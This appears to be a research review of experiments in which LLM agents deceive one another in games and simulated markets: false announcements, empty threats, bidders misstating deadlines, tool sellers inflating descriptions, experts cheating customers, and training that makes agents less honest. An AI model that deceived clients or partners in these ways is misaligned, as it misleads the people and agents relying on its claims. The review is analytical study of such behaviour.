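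The prompts also show the agent its own plan again before it announces and before it acts. An agent that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" therefore has written instructions to follow at both steps. This probably makes plans and actions agree more often than they otherwise would, which raises the premeditation rate.

The protocol can't be the whole cause, though. Claude answered the same questions in the weakest link game and never broke an announcement or planned to. Llama broke only a tenth of its announcements in the fishing game. Whatever the wording suggests, agents act on it only in some games.

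Much the same team tested the objection with a different set-up in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Shi, Zhang and colleagues put agents running GPT-5.4 in a simulation where they gathered resources for a settlement. The agents were given their goals as a story and could write whatever they liked to each other. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Over 6,000 agent-rounds, the researchers compared groups whose goals were aligned, competing or mixed.

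| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages | Planned rounds as a share of planned and impulsive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 19% |
| Competing | 21.65% | 80% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | Not stated |

Models deceive each other even when nobody mentions deception. Agents with the same goals did so most, which is odd because they had the least to gain. The gap between them and competing agents was even larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity rather than per message, because competing agents hoarded resources and withdrew from conversation. Agents also made things up two to seven times as often in late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. Some of the false messages among agents with the same goals may be errors or improvisation under pressure, which would fit their low share of planned rounds.

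The planned deception was very different from that in the earlier games. In 61% to 93% of the rounds that the researchers classed as premeditated, the agent withheld something rather than sending a deceptive message. Shi and colleagues call this strategic silence, and argue that planned deception moves from false commitments to withholding once silence is an option. In *When Agents Lie*, every agent had to announce an action in every round, so an agent with something to hide had to either lie or reveal it.

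This supports half of the objection. Agents lie even when researchers don't ask about lying, but forcing them to speak probably makes them lie in some cases where they would otherwise have stayed silent. The comparison can't show how many, because the model, the task and the counting method changed along with the prompts. A cleaner test would keep the diners game and give agents the option of announcing nothing.

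A silent candidate poses a different problem for a hiring agent than a lying candidate does because, like the silent agents in Song and colleagues' model, it has announced nothing that a later check could show to be false.

### Many empty threats, few betrayals

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wording more directly, by changing one instruction within the same game. The game had 20 agents running GPT-5-mini, each with industries and weapons, and their production used up a shared natural environment. Each agent had about five neighbours on a fixed network and could declare which of them, if any, it would attack on the next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did.

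When the prompt gave no instructions about lying, 44% of the agents' declarations turned out false. Adding a single line that allowed agents to lie raised the rate to 65%.

The false declarations came in three kinds:

| Kind | What the agent declared | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | An attack | Attacked nobody |
| Diversion | An attack on one neighbour | Attacked a different one |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked |

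Bluffs and diversions made up nearly all of the misreported intentions. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations when agents had permission to lie. Promising peace and then attacking, the closest behavior here to that of the deceiver in the trust game, accounted for only 0.4% to 2%.

Those percentages are shares of all declarations, so a low rate of backstabbing doesn't mean that agents nearly always kept their promises of peace. A neighbour deciding whether to lower its guard needs to know what share of peace promises agents broke. If agents promised peace in 50% of their declarations and backstabbed in 2%, they broke one such promise in 25. If they promised peace in only 4% and backstabbed in 2%, they broke half.

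Many of the false declarations may also have been honest when the agents made them. Agents declared their targets a full turn ahead, and before then other agents could attack the declaring agent, or weaken or eliminate its target. The comparison did not include the agents' private plans, so a declaration counted as a bluff could have been a lie or a change of mind.

Still, the pattern resembles one in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, in which GPT-5.2 kept its promises to cooperate with people but carried out only about half of its threats. Models may be more willing to make empty threats than to betray someone they have promised to leave alone. Bhandary and colleagues suggest the reason may be fear of retaliation or something the model learned in training, but they tested neither explanation.

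### How far agents believe each other

False declarations can still influence the agents that hear them. When Bhandary and colleagues switched declarations on, the share of simulations in which all agents died fell from 40% to 7%. But attacks rose from 303 to 334 per simulation and the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, so declarations seem to have directed the fighting rather than reduced it.

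In some simulations, the agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been so far. The overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same, but backstabbing became rarer still, and extinction fell from 13% of simulations to none. The agents hearing the declarations may have made good use of the records.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues asked agents to rate their trust in each other after each round, from 1 (the other agent will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (it reliably follows through). In some groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, the share of false announcements in the diners game fell from about 90% in the first round to zero in the fourth, while the average trust rating rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. Every agent in these groups still ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned exactly $2.00.

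In the same game, Llama agents playing among themselves gave each other an average rating of 1.07, close to the lowest possible. They had good reason to doubt each other's announcements, but they were earning $2.99 a round from each other's restraint. An agent that picked its partners by these ratings would choose a candid Claude agent that orders the expensive dish rather than a Llama agent that says it will order it but doesn't, and would earn less as a result.

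The Llama agent that played with four Claude agents and announced first came to trust them more, raising its average rating of them from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the late ones while earning almost nothing. The rating is reasonable if it measures whether the Claude agents did what they said, since they mostly did, but it is useless for deciding whether the Llama agent should keep dining with them.

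A hiring agent needs to predict both whether a candidate will do what it says and whether what it does will be worth having. The scale combines these predictions by putting "defect" and "lie" at the same end. In the trust game, both have the same answer, because every partner promises to share and only the honest ones do. The answers differ when agents admit that they won't cooperate, or cooperate after saying that they won't.

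### What changes when agents can leave

Three of these experiments did not let an agent choose whom to deal with. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the model had no partners and received only a description of what others had announced. In *When Agents Lie*, the researchers assigned the groups, and nobody could leave for ten rounds. The agents in the sustainability game could choose whom to attack, but their neighbours stayed the same. The agents in the settlement simulation could stop talking to each other, but the results concern what they said and withheld, not whom they picked as partners.

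The experiments can therefore show how risky it would be to believe an announcement, but not how often a false one wins an agent a partner. The risk looks considerable when agents have no shared history. In the first round of the diners game, 90% of announcements by GPT agents and all of those by Claude agents were false. If a partner in the trust game kept its promise only a tenth of the time, a chooser would get 0.3 on average by believing the promise and 1 by staying out.

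The Claude agents were more honest in the later rounds, where they soon began to announce the expensive dish and then order it. They lost nothing by this, because the other four agents had to share the bill whatever the Claude agents announced. If those four could have found another table, a Claude agent that admitted its plans would have dined alone and would have had a reason to go back to promising the cheap dish.

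## Experiments in which AI agents compete to be chosen

Unlike the agents in the diners game, an agent looking for work can lose work by being honest, because the client can hire another agent if its honest offer is unattractive. Competition therefore gives it a reason to misstate what it can or will do.

### Two bidders and a client

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for a client's job in 50 invented scenarios. In one of them, a clothing brand wants an online shop built within 14 days for no more than $5,000. The first bidder would accept $3,500 but needs at least 21 days. The second could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so an honest bidder has to admit to a shortcoming.

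The client is a GPT-4o agent that has no information except what the bidders tell it. Another GPT-4o agent compares the bids with each bidder's true costs, skills and timetable, and counts the false claims. Some of these concern ability, such as years of experience. Others are close to misreported intentions, because a bidder that needs 21 days and promises to finish in 14 can't be planning to meet that deadline.

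Nearly all the bidders made false claims before they could learn from experience. Six models from 2025, told only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single bids. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to 90% to 98%.

Ying and colleagues then let one bidder in each pair review a session, work out why it had won or lost, and rewrite its own instructions. They ran this loop only once. The table shows the results for bidders without explicit permission to deceive, before and after the revision:

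| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

All six models won more bids and deceived the client more often. Ying and colleagues conclude that competing agents drift towards deception because it wins bids, but their figures have problems. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. In the single bids that supply the "before" figures, they add up to between 4% and 12%, and the paper doesn't explain why, so it is unclear how much of the rise in wins comes from better bidding.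 Even after the revision, every model won fewer than half of its bids, whereas a client choosing at random would have picked it half the time.

The deception figures also seem inconsistent. A bidder that speaks only once can make a false claim in only one turn, so the "before" figures in the last two columns should be identical.

False promises also had a built-in advantage. The prompt asked the client to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet its conditions. In the online shop scenario, only a bidder that lied could pass this test. The client could not ask for proof or look up past work. Two human experts who applied the same criteria agreed with 96% of the client's choices, so this advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o being unusually easy to deceive.

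The win rates do add up to 100% in a separate experiment, where two different models debated over several turns in front of the client. Seven pairs of models debated both with and without permission to deceive. In 11 of these 14 contests, the model that made more false claims per session won more often. In two it won less often, and in one both models made the same number of false claims. This is the study's best evidence that false claims attract clients, but the two models in a contest never differed by more than half a false claim per session. The paper reports each pair in only one order, so some winners may have had a better private profile or been more persuasive.

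Ying and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from one of these pairs and argue that restraint beats constant fabrication. Kimi K2 won 80% of its contests with Qwen3-Max when neither had permission to deceive, and 66% when both did. Because each contest one bidder loses is won by the other, Qwen's win rate rose from 20% to 34%. The change shows that permission to deceive helped Qwen more than Kimi, but it doesn't show whether restraint is the better strategy.

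### Bidders told to be honest

Every group of bidders deceived the client in most sessions, which leaves no honest group for comparison. Ying and colleagues tried to produce more honest bidders by telling some agents not to lie when they revised their instructions. They also warned these agents that being caught would ruin their reputation, although nobody in the experiment could catch them. They told other agents to win at all costs. These runs covered three models and ten scenarios, and all the agents started with permission to deceive.

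Bidders told to be honest still won, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. But despite the instruction, these bidders made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi averaged 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised their instructions freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although by their own definition it counts only false claims.

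They also tested the instructions that agents had written after one scenario in nine others. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with the instructions they had written to win at all costs, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its honesty instructions. The researchers conclude that deception transfers better to new tasks than honesty does. With nine scenarios, though, the gap is about three jobs, and Qwen's honesty instructions still won at least three times as often as the unrevised ones.

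When asked afterwards, the agents usually recognised their false claims. Those that had revised freely or with the honesty instruction acknowledged every deceptive statement the auditor had found. When told to win at all costs, Gemini agents acknowledged 67% of theirs and Qwen agents 70%. Confusion therefore probably doesn't explain most of the false bids, though an agent can recognise a false claim afterwards without having planned it.

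### Real tools with false descriptions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had sellers offer real tools, which let them measure how much false claims harmed the buyer. They took ten data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. They ran each tool on thirty products or accounts and recorded which of twelve fields it returned, such as a product's price or an account's number of followers. This gave them 360 questions per platform and a complete record of which tools could answer each. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the other Amazon tools could answer none.

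The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer read descriptions of ten tools, each up to 300 characters long, in random order and under code names, and chose one tool. All the tools had the same price, and the buyer saw no ratings or usage figures and had no memory of earlier questions.

Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The prompt instructed the seller to try to be selected more often in the next round, and neither encouraged nor discouraged exaggeration. The seller could see one real output record from its own tool, every tool's current description, and how often buyers had just chosen each tool, but never the buyers' questions. All ten sellers in a market ran the same model, and Tang and colleagues compared five models.

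They counted false claims in two ways. A claimed field is *unsupported* if it is missing from the output record the seller saw, and *overclaimed* if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the thirty products or accounts. An unsupported claim suggests dishonesty because the seller had evidence against it, although one record can't show everything a tool might return. An overclaimed field makes the description inaccurate regardless of what the seller knew. Both are false claims about capability rather than misreported intentions, since the seller cannot change what its tool does.

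On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions contained 0.4 overclaimed fields on average. By the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the seller models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini sellers also made seven to nine times as many unsupported claims as the sellers running the next worst model.

The following table shows how these descriptions affected the buyers' choices. A range gives the results for the two buyers.

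| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Questions answered, Amazon | Questions answered, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% | 87–89% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% | 91–92% | 78–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% | 83–93% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% | 89–94% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% | 87–90% | 75% |
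| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% | 29–31% | 40% |

The best tool lost at least ten percentage points of its share in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. This usually harmed buyers little. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, for example, the best tool's share fell from 63% to 21%, but buyers still got answers to nearly 90% of their questions because they switched to other capable tools. The second-best tool can answer 83% of the questions by itself.

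Buyers can also respond very differently to the same descriptions, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, Claude Code chose the best tool about 90% of the time, while Codex chose it 8% of the time.

With four of the five seller models, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it often improved. On Instagram, Claude Code's success rose from 74% to about 90% with Claude, GPT or Grok sellers. Many of the original descriptions used vague phrases like "all fields", which the seller agents replaced with the names of particular fields. Competing sellers made more false claims, but also more useful true ones.

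Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from about 89% to about 30%. A buyer that chose its tools at random would get answers to 28% of the questions.

### When descriptions stop being informative

One of the Amazon tools is a database of sellers' contact details, which cannot answer any of the 360 questions. In a market where Claude Code was the buyer, the tool's Gemini seller described it accurately at first, and Claude Code never chose it. By the fourth round, the seller was presenting the tool as a product scraper, a program that collects product data, and Claude Code chose it ten times. The seller then copied the leading tools' opening sentence and list of fields, and Claude Code chose the tool up to 53 times in a round. Twice the seller went back to describing a database of sellers, and both times Claude Code stopped choosing the tool until the seller copied the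 others again.

The tool never changed, so its false description almost certainly won it those choices. But copying the others only got the database about an equal share from a buyer that could no longer tell the tools apart. It won 40 of the 360 choices in the twelfth round and 35 in the last, while an equal split among the ten tools would have given each 36.

The gain from a false claim shrinks as more sellers make it. Suppose three out of ten tools can answer a question, which is close to the Amazon average, and the buyer picks at random among the tools that claim they can. If only the three capable tools make the claim, the buyer always gets an answer. If one incapable tool joins them, it wins a quarter of the choices and the buyer's success rate falls to 75%. If all ten make the claim, each wins a tenth of the choices and the buyer succeeds only 30% of the time, so the claim no longer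 helps the buyer choose.

The Gemini sellers came close to this last case. The average overlap between their descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means that two descriptions use exactly the same words. In one round, six tools had descriptions copied from the product scraper's, with the same opening sentence.

Buyers responded by choosing the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% under the other seller models. The experiment reshuffled the list for every question, so choosing the first tool was the same as choosing at random. If a store always listed its tools in the same order, this habit would send most buyers to one tool, whether or not it was any good.

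Unlike the deceivers in the five-candidate example, these sellers mostly made the same promises as everyone else. Buyers therefore lost the benefit of comparing tools, but they weren't systematically steered towards the worst ones. In the Gemini markets, buyers still chose incapable tools between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. In the other markets, they never did so in more than 18 of the 7,200 choices.

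Cheap talk theory predicts that every seller will make whatever claim wins customers, but only one of the five models behaved roughly this way. In the comparable markets run by the other four, the seller of the contact database had no customers in the last round but still described it as a database of sellers.

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the seller agents' restraint. Another possible reason is that the sellers didn't know what buyers were asking for. The Claude seller advertised its database to people looking for suppliers, but there were no such people. It also started each round with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not know that the same approach had kept failing. Each model ran in its own company's software, which may also account for part of the difference.

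A clear instruction made a large difference to the Gemini sellers. Tang and colleagues repeated the Amazon market for ten rounds with an added sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns. In the second half of these runs, Claude Code got answers to 94% of its questions, compared with 41% in the same rounds under the original prompt. It got answers to only 30% under a different prompt, which told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers hardly changed under either prompt.

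This instruction worked much better than the one in the bidding experiment. It may have helped that sellers were told exactly which claims to avoid and that each had an output record to check them against. The models were also about a year newer. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions and has little reason to include such a sentence. Tang and colleagues also cite a simulated market by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which merchant agents invented product features while trying to beat a rival, even when told to be honest.

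A marketplace could notice the problem early if it checked descriptions against actual outputs. In every Gemini market, unsupported claims rose within the first three rewrites above the highest level seen under any other model. Buyers' success fell at the same time or later, in one case not until the eleventh round. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show each tool's description alongside the platform's own records of what the tool returns. These records would expose false claims about what a tool can do, but not false promises about future work.

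### Choosing by price

Sellers can also attract customers they plan to cheat, without making any false statement. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as medical or legal advice, where customers can't tell what kind of help they need.

Four experts and four consumers all run on GPT-5.1. Each consumer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability. Experts offer two treatments: a cheap one that costs them 2 and solves only small problems, and an expensive one that costs them 6 and solves both. A consumer whose problem is solved gets 10 minus the price, and one who chooses no expert gets 1.6. Experts announce only a price for each treatment. Once a consumer has chosen an expert, the expert can give the cheap treatment for a big problem, or give the cheap treatment and charge for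 the expensive one.

In single encounters without further rules, consumers avoided experts whose prompts gave them no particular objective. These experts charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers began to buy, but the experts did not become more honest. When consumers couldn't recognise experts from earlier rounds, experts gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of big problems, compared with 73% in an earlier experiment with people and almost the same rules.

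Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers looked mostly at how high the prices were, not at what the prices implied about the experts' incentives. In one version of the market, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, so they earned more from whichever treatment had the larger markup. Experts without an objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and about 7 for the expensive one. They made 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to give everybody the cheap one. All the consumers hired these experts, even though a consumer treated this way gets 1 on average (half of 10, minus 4), which is less than the 1.6 for staying out.

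Other experts, whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, charged about 5 and 9 for the two treatments. They made 3 on either treatment, so they gained nothing by choosing the wrong one. No consumer hired them, apparently because of the price. Avoiding them was still wise, because they also planned to cheat.

Choosing by price can favour cheats. An expert that always gives the cheap treatment saves 4 on every big problem and can use some of the saving to lower its price. An honest expert that matched the lower price might lose money. In the lease example, a hiring agent that took the cheapest of several offers could likewise favour a cheat, because a translator that plans to skip thirty pages can afford to charge less.

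Recognising experts from earlier rounds did not reliably protect consumers. When the experts had no objective, the four consumers earned a total of 184 over 16 rounds if they could recognise experts and 103 if they couldn't. When the experts were self-interested, recognising them reduced the consumers' total from 160 to 55. The consumers kept buying even though they would have earned 102 by staying out every time.

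Changing the experts' objective had a much larger effect. In the same market, experts prompted to maximise the combined payoff gave the cheap treatment for only 3% to 6% of big problems. They also charged so little that they lost money, so an owner would probably not keep running such an agent for long.

### Choosing by personality

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's personality affects its chances of being chosen when ability and price are equal. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 each received a task and chose a partner from six candidates. Short profiles described the candidates' personalities, and the agents were told in the prompt that all six had the same model, tools, speed and cost.

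Agents with no assigned personality made 150 choices, picking the conscientious candidate 69% of the time, the imaginative one 22% and the anxious but vigilant one 9%. They chose the imaginative candidate for every creative task, but the conscientious one for at least 90% of the tasks in planning, problem solving and bringing information together. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents treated personality as evidence of skill, despite being told that all the candidates were equally able.

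No agent chose the agreeable candidate in this experiment or in 225 further choices by agents with personalities of their own. The candidate's profile called it "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating", so a deceiver that wanted work from these agents would have gained nothing by presenting itself as cooperative. It would have done better to copy the conscientious candidate, whose profile said it "reliably finishes what it starts". That claim is close to a promise about future work, and a deceiver could write it as easily as a claim to be cooperative.

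Copying the client's personality would not have helped either. Agents with an assigned personality chose a partner like themselves 11% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Conscientious agents chose a conscientious partner only 29% of the time and often preferred an imaginative or vigilant one. They usually explained that such a partner would add something they lacked.

The agreeable candidate may have lost partly because of the drawback named in its profile. Every profile named one, and this candidate's was a reluctance to disagree even when disagreement might be useful. The tasks also gave the partners no reason to cheat each other. An agent might value a cooperative partner more for sharing money than for planning a product launch.

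### Misleading claims that bring no profit

An agent can also mislead others without gaining from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so a deal was possible. In some games, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing the first agent's. The agents had six rounds to agree on a price and could send a message with each offer.

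The better-informed agents regularly misled the others about their own limits. In one case, a Claude seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. An AI judge rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), and the informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 across five models. The uninformed agents were slightly credulous, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 is neutral.

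With all five models, the uninformed agent ended up with 58% to 70% of the gains from trade, although game theory predicts that the informed agent should capture most of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents started with ambitious offers and the informed ones then moved towards them. Misleading messages did not make up for weak bargaining. Neither agent could switch to another partner, so the experiment can't show whether misleading messages would have attracted a partner.

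Training an agent to earn more made it better at bargaining but less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the gains. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. Trained sellers moved the price in their favour by 35% to 47% of that gap, and their honesty rating fell by as much as 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money on their deals.

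Training changed the agents' offers much more than their language, which stayed bland and polite, so their profits may have come from learning to hold out for more rather than from dishonesty. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the two sides reached fewer deals than untrained agents and earned less in total.

Training can also reward an agent for winning customers instead of making a profit. Tang and colleagues cite *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), in which models trained to win sales or votes became more deceptive. In the tool market, sellers run by four models also competed for customers but were not trained on the results, and their false claims stayed fairly limited. An owner that keeps training its agent on the number of jobs it wins might gradually make it more deceptive.

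### Promises that somebody has to carry out

None of these five experiments fully combines stated intentions, a free choice of partner and a later decision about whether to do what was promised:

| Experiment | What agents could misstate | Whom the chooser could pick | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for a job | Price, timetable and skills | One of two bidders | Nobody did the job |
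| Tool market | What a tool returns | One of ten tools | The tool either returned the answer or didn't |
| Expert services | Nothing, since they announced only prices | One of four experts, or nobody | The expert could cheat |
| Personality profiles | Nothing, since researchers wrote the profiles | One of six candidates | Nobody did the task |
| Bargaining | Their own price limits | Nobody else | They traded at the agreed price or not at all |

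Tang and colleagues mention a simulated market by Lei and colleagues (2026) that seems closer to the missing case, because its sellers advertised high-quality goods and then shipped low-quality ones.

The bidding experiment could become a direct test with a few changes. The winner would have to do the job, with the option of cutting corners, and the client would see the result before hiring again. Some bidders would have to be honest, so that researchers could compare their win rates with those of deceivers. The client would also need the option of hiring nobody, because a client who has to choose between two liars always rewards one of them.

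Such a test could also measure how agents behave after a false promise has won them the job, which the existing experiments leave out. A developer that needs 21 days but promised 14 might deliver late, hand over half the shop on time, or admit the problem on the first day. The same winning bid would lead to a different loss for the client in each case.

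## Experiments on what makes AI agents keep cooperating

A client can worry less about false promises if the agent it hires has a reason to do the job properly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four arrangements that can provide such a reason: repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts. The agents did not choose partners or announce their intentions, so the scores measure cooperation rather than honesty.

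### Four mechanisms in one game

In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does. In single games without a mechanism, five of the six models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time.

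Under repetition, the same two agents keep playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Both agents see what each did in the last three rounds. An agent that defects gains 1 now but can lose 1 in every later round if its partner retaliates. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50%, the same threshold as in the trust game.

In the reputation setup, agents get a new, randomly chosen partner every round and see that partner's last few games. In a second version, they also see what the partner's earlier partners did in other games.

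A mediator acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. Suppose the mediator's published rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. If the other agent doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice.

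A contract changes the payoffs by making the agents pay each other. Suppose each agent that cooperates receives 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and they get 2 each. If only one cooperates, its payoff rises from 0 to 2 and the defector's falls from 3 to 1. Each agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

The agents had to design good mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for the proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to that mediator or accept that contract.

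### What the scores show

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each has an incentive to undercut the other.

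In the table, a score of 0 is the average payoff if everybody defects, and 100 is the average payoff if everybody cooperates. The paper gives the overall averages on this scale. The scores for single games are converted from the average payoffs it reports.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
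| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts did best on average, mostly because of their scores in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, given enough information and a high enough chance of further rounds. But everybody defecting is still an equilibrium, so the scores partly reflect how easily agents find the cooperative one. A good contract makes this easy because agents that have accepted it no longer have to guess what the others will do. Mediators scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the best choice, but it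 still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

The average score in the trust game measures how often first players invested, not how often second players shared. The two players get 20 between them if the first player invests, whether or not the second shares, and 8 if the first player doesn't invest. Under repetition, second players probably did share, since an investor who kept getting nothing back would presumably stop. Under reputation, where each investor is new, the score is weaker evidence of sharing.

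Averages can also hide losses under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in contract games. An agent that accepts bad terms can end up worse off even when enforcement secures cooperation.

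The researchers also simulated what happens when users switch to the models that earn more. The average score fell from 7 to 2 without a mechanism, but rose to 99 or 100 with repetition, mediators or contracts. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed how common the six models were. None of them could learn to exploit a mechanism, and no owner could bring in an agent built to do so.

### When partners change

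The average score fell from 59 when agents played the same partner repeatedly to 32 when they met a new partner every round and could see that partner's record. The score fell to 23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. In theory, this extra information should help agents distinguish cheats from agents that punish cheats.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Unexpectedly, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If agents in a market behaved this way, even an honest agent would do better to return under a new name after each job than to build up a good record.

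This comparison may partly reflect timing, because only agents in their first round had no history. By the second round, an agent could have met a defector and become more cautious with everybody, including partners with good records. Tewolde and colleagues found that models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, and almost never mentioned returning a favour. Introducing newcomers in later rounds would show whether the models really prefer strangers to proven cooperators.

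The agents also departed from the incentives when the game was likely to last longer. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' records, the score fell from 54 to 32 when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

### Two studies in which reputation works

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with a system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running GPT-4o mini interacted in pairs. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, gave the partner a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep it as a contact. The agent could also gossip about the partner to one other agent, which rated the gossip's credibility and could drop the partner too.

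The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, chose whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments. In the investment scenario, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can either divide it as proposed or break its word. Unlike the experiments in the previous section, this scenario fully combines stated intentions, partner choice and a later chance to cheat.

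| Version | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Joined the programme | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These rates come from the last five rounds. They show that trustees eventually kept nearly all their proposals, but not how many investors a deceiver attracted before its record began to deter them.

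The prompts told half of the agents to be altruistic and the other half to put their own gains first. Without the system, even the altruists must have mostly stopped cooperating, so their presence alone doesn't explain the results. With the full system, agents cooperated 93% of the time overall. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. They may have cooperated less than that, because agents that others had dropped probably played less.

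Gossip added only two to four percentage points. Most of the improvement came from agents remembering their own partners and being free to drop them. RepuNet is therefore better evidence for the effect of partner selection than for that of reputation, which requires information to reach agents that have not dealt with the partner before.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested reputation more directly with a system called ALIGN. Every agent's goal was to maximise its own long-term payoff. In each round, the program randomly paired agents that had not been paired before. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up some payoff to bring the other a larger benefit. Only those two saw whether the donor gave. The recipient then posted a public, possibly false, message about the donor.

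| Model | Donors gave without gossip | Donors gave with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
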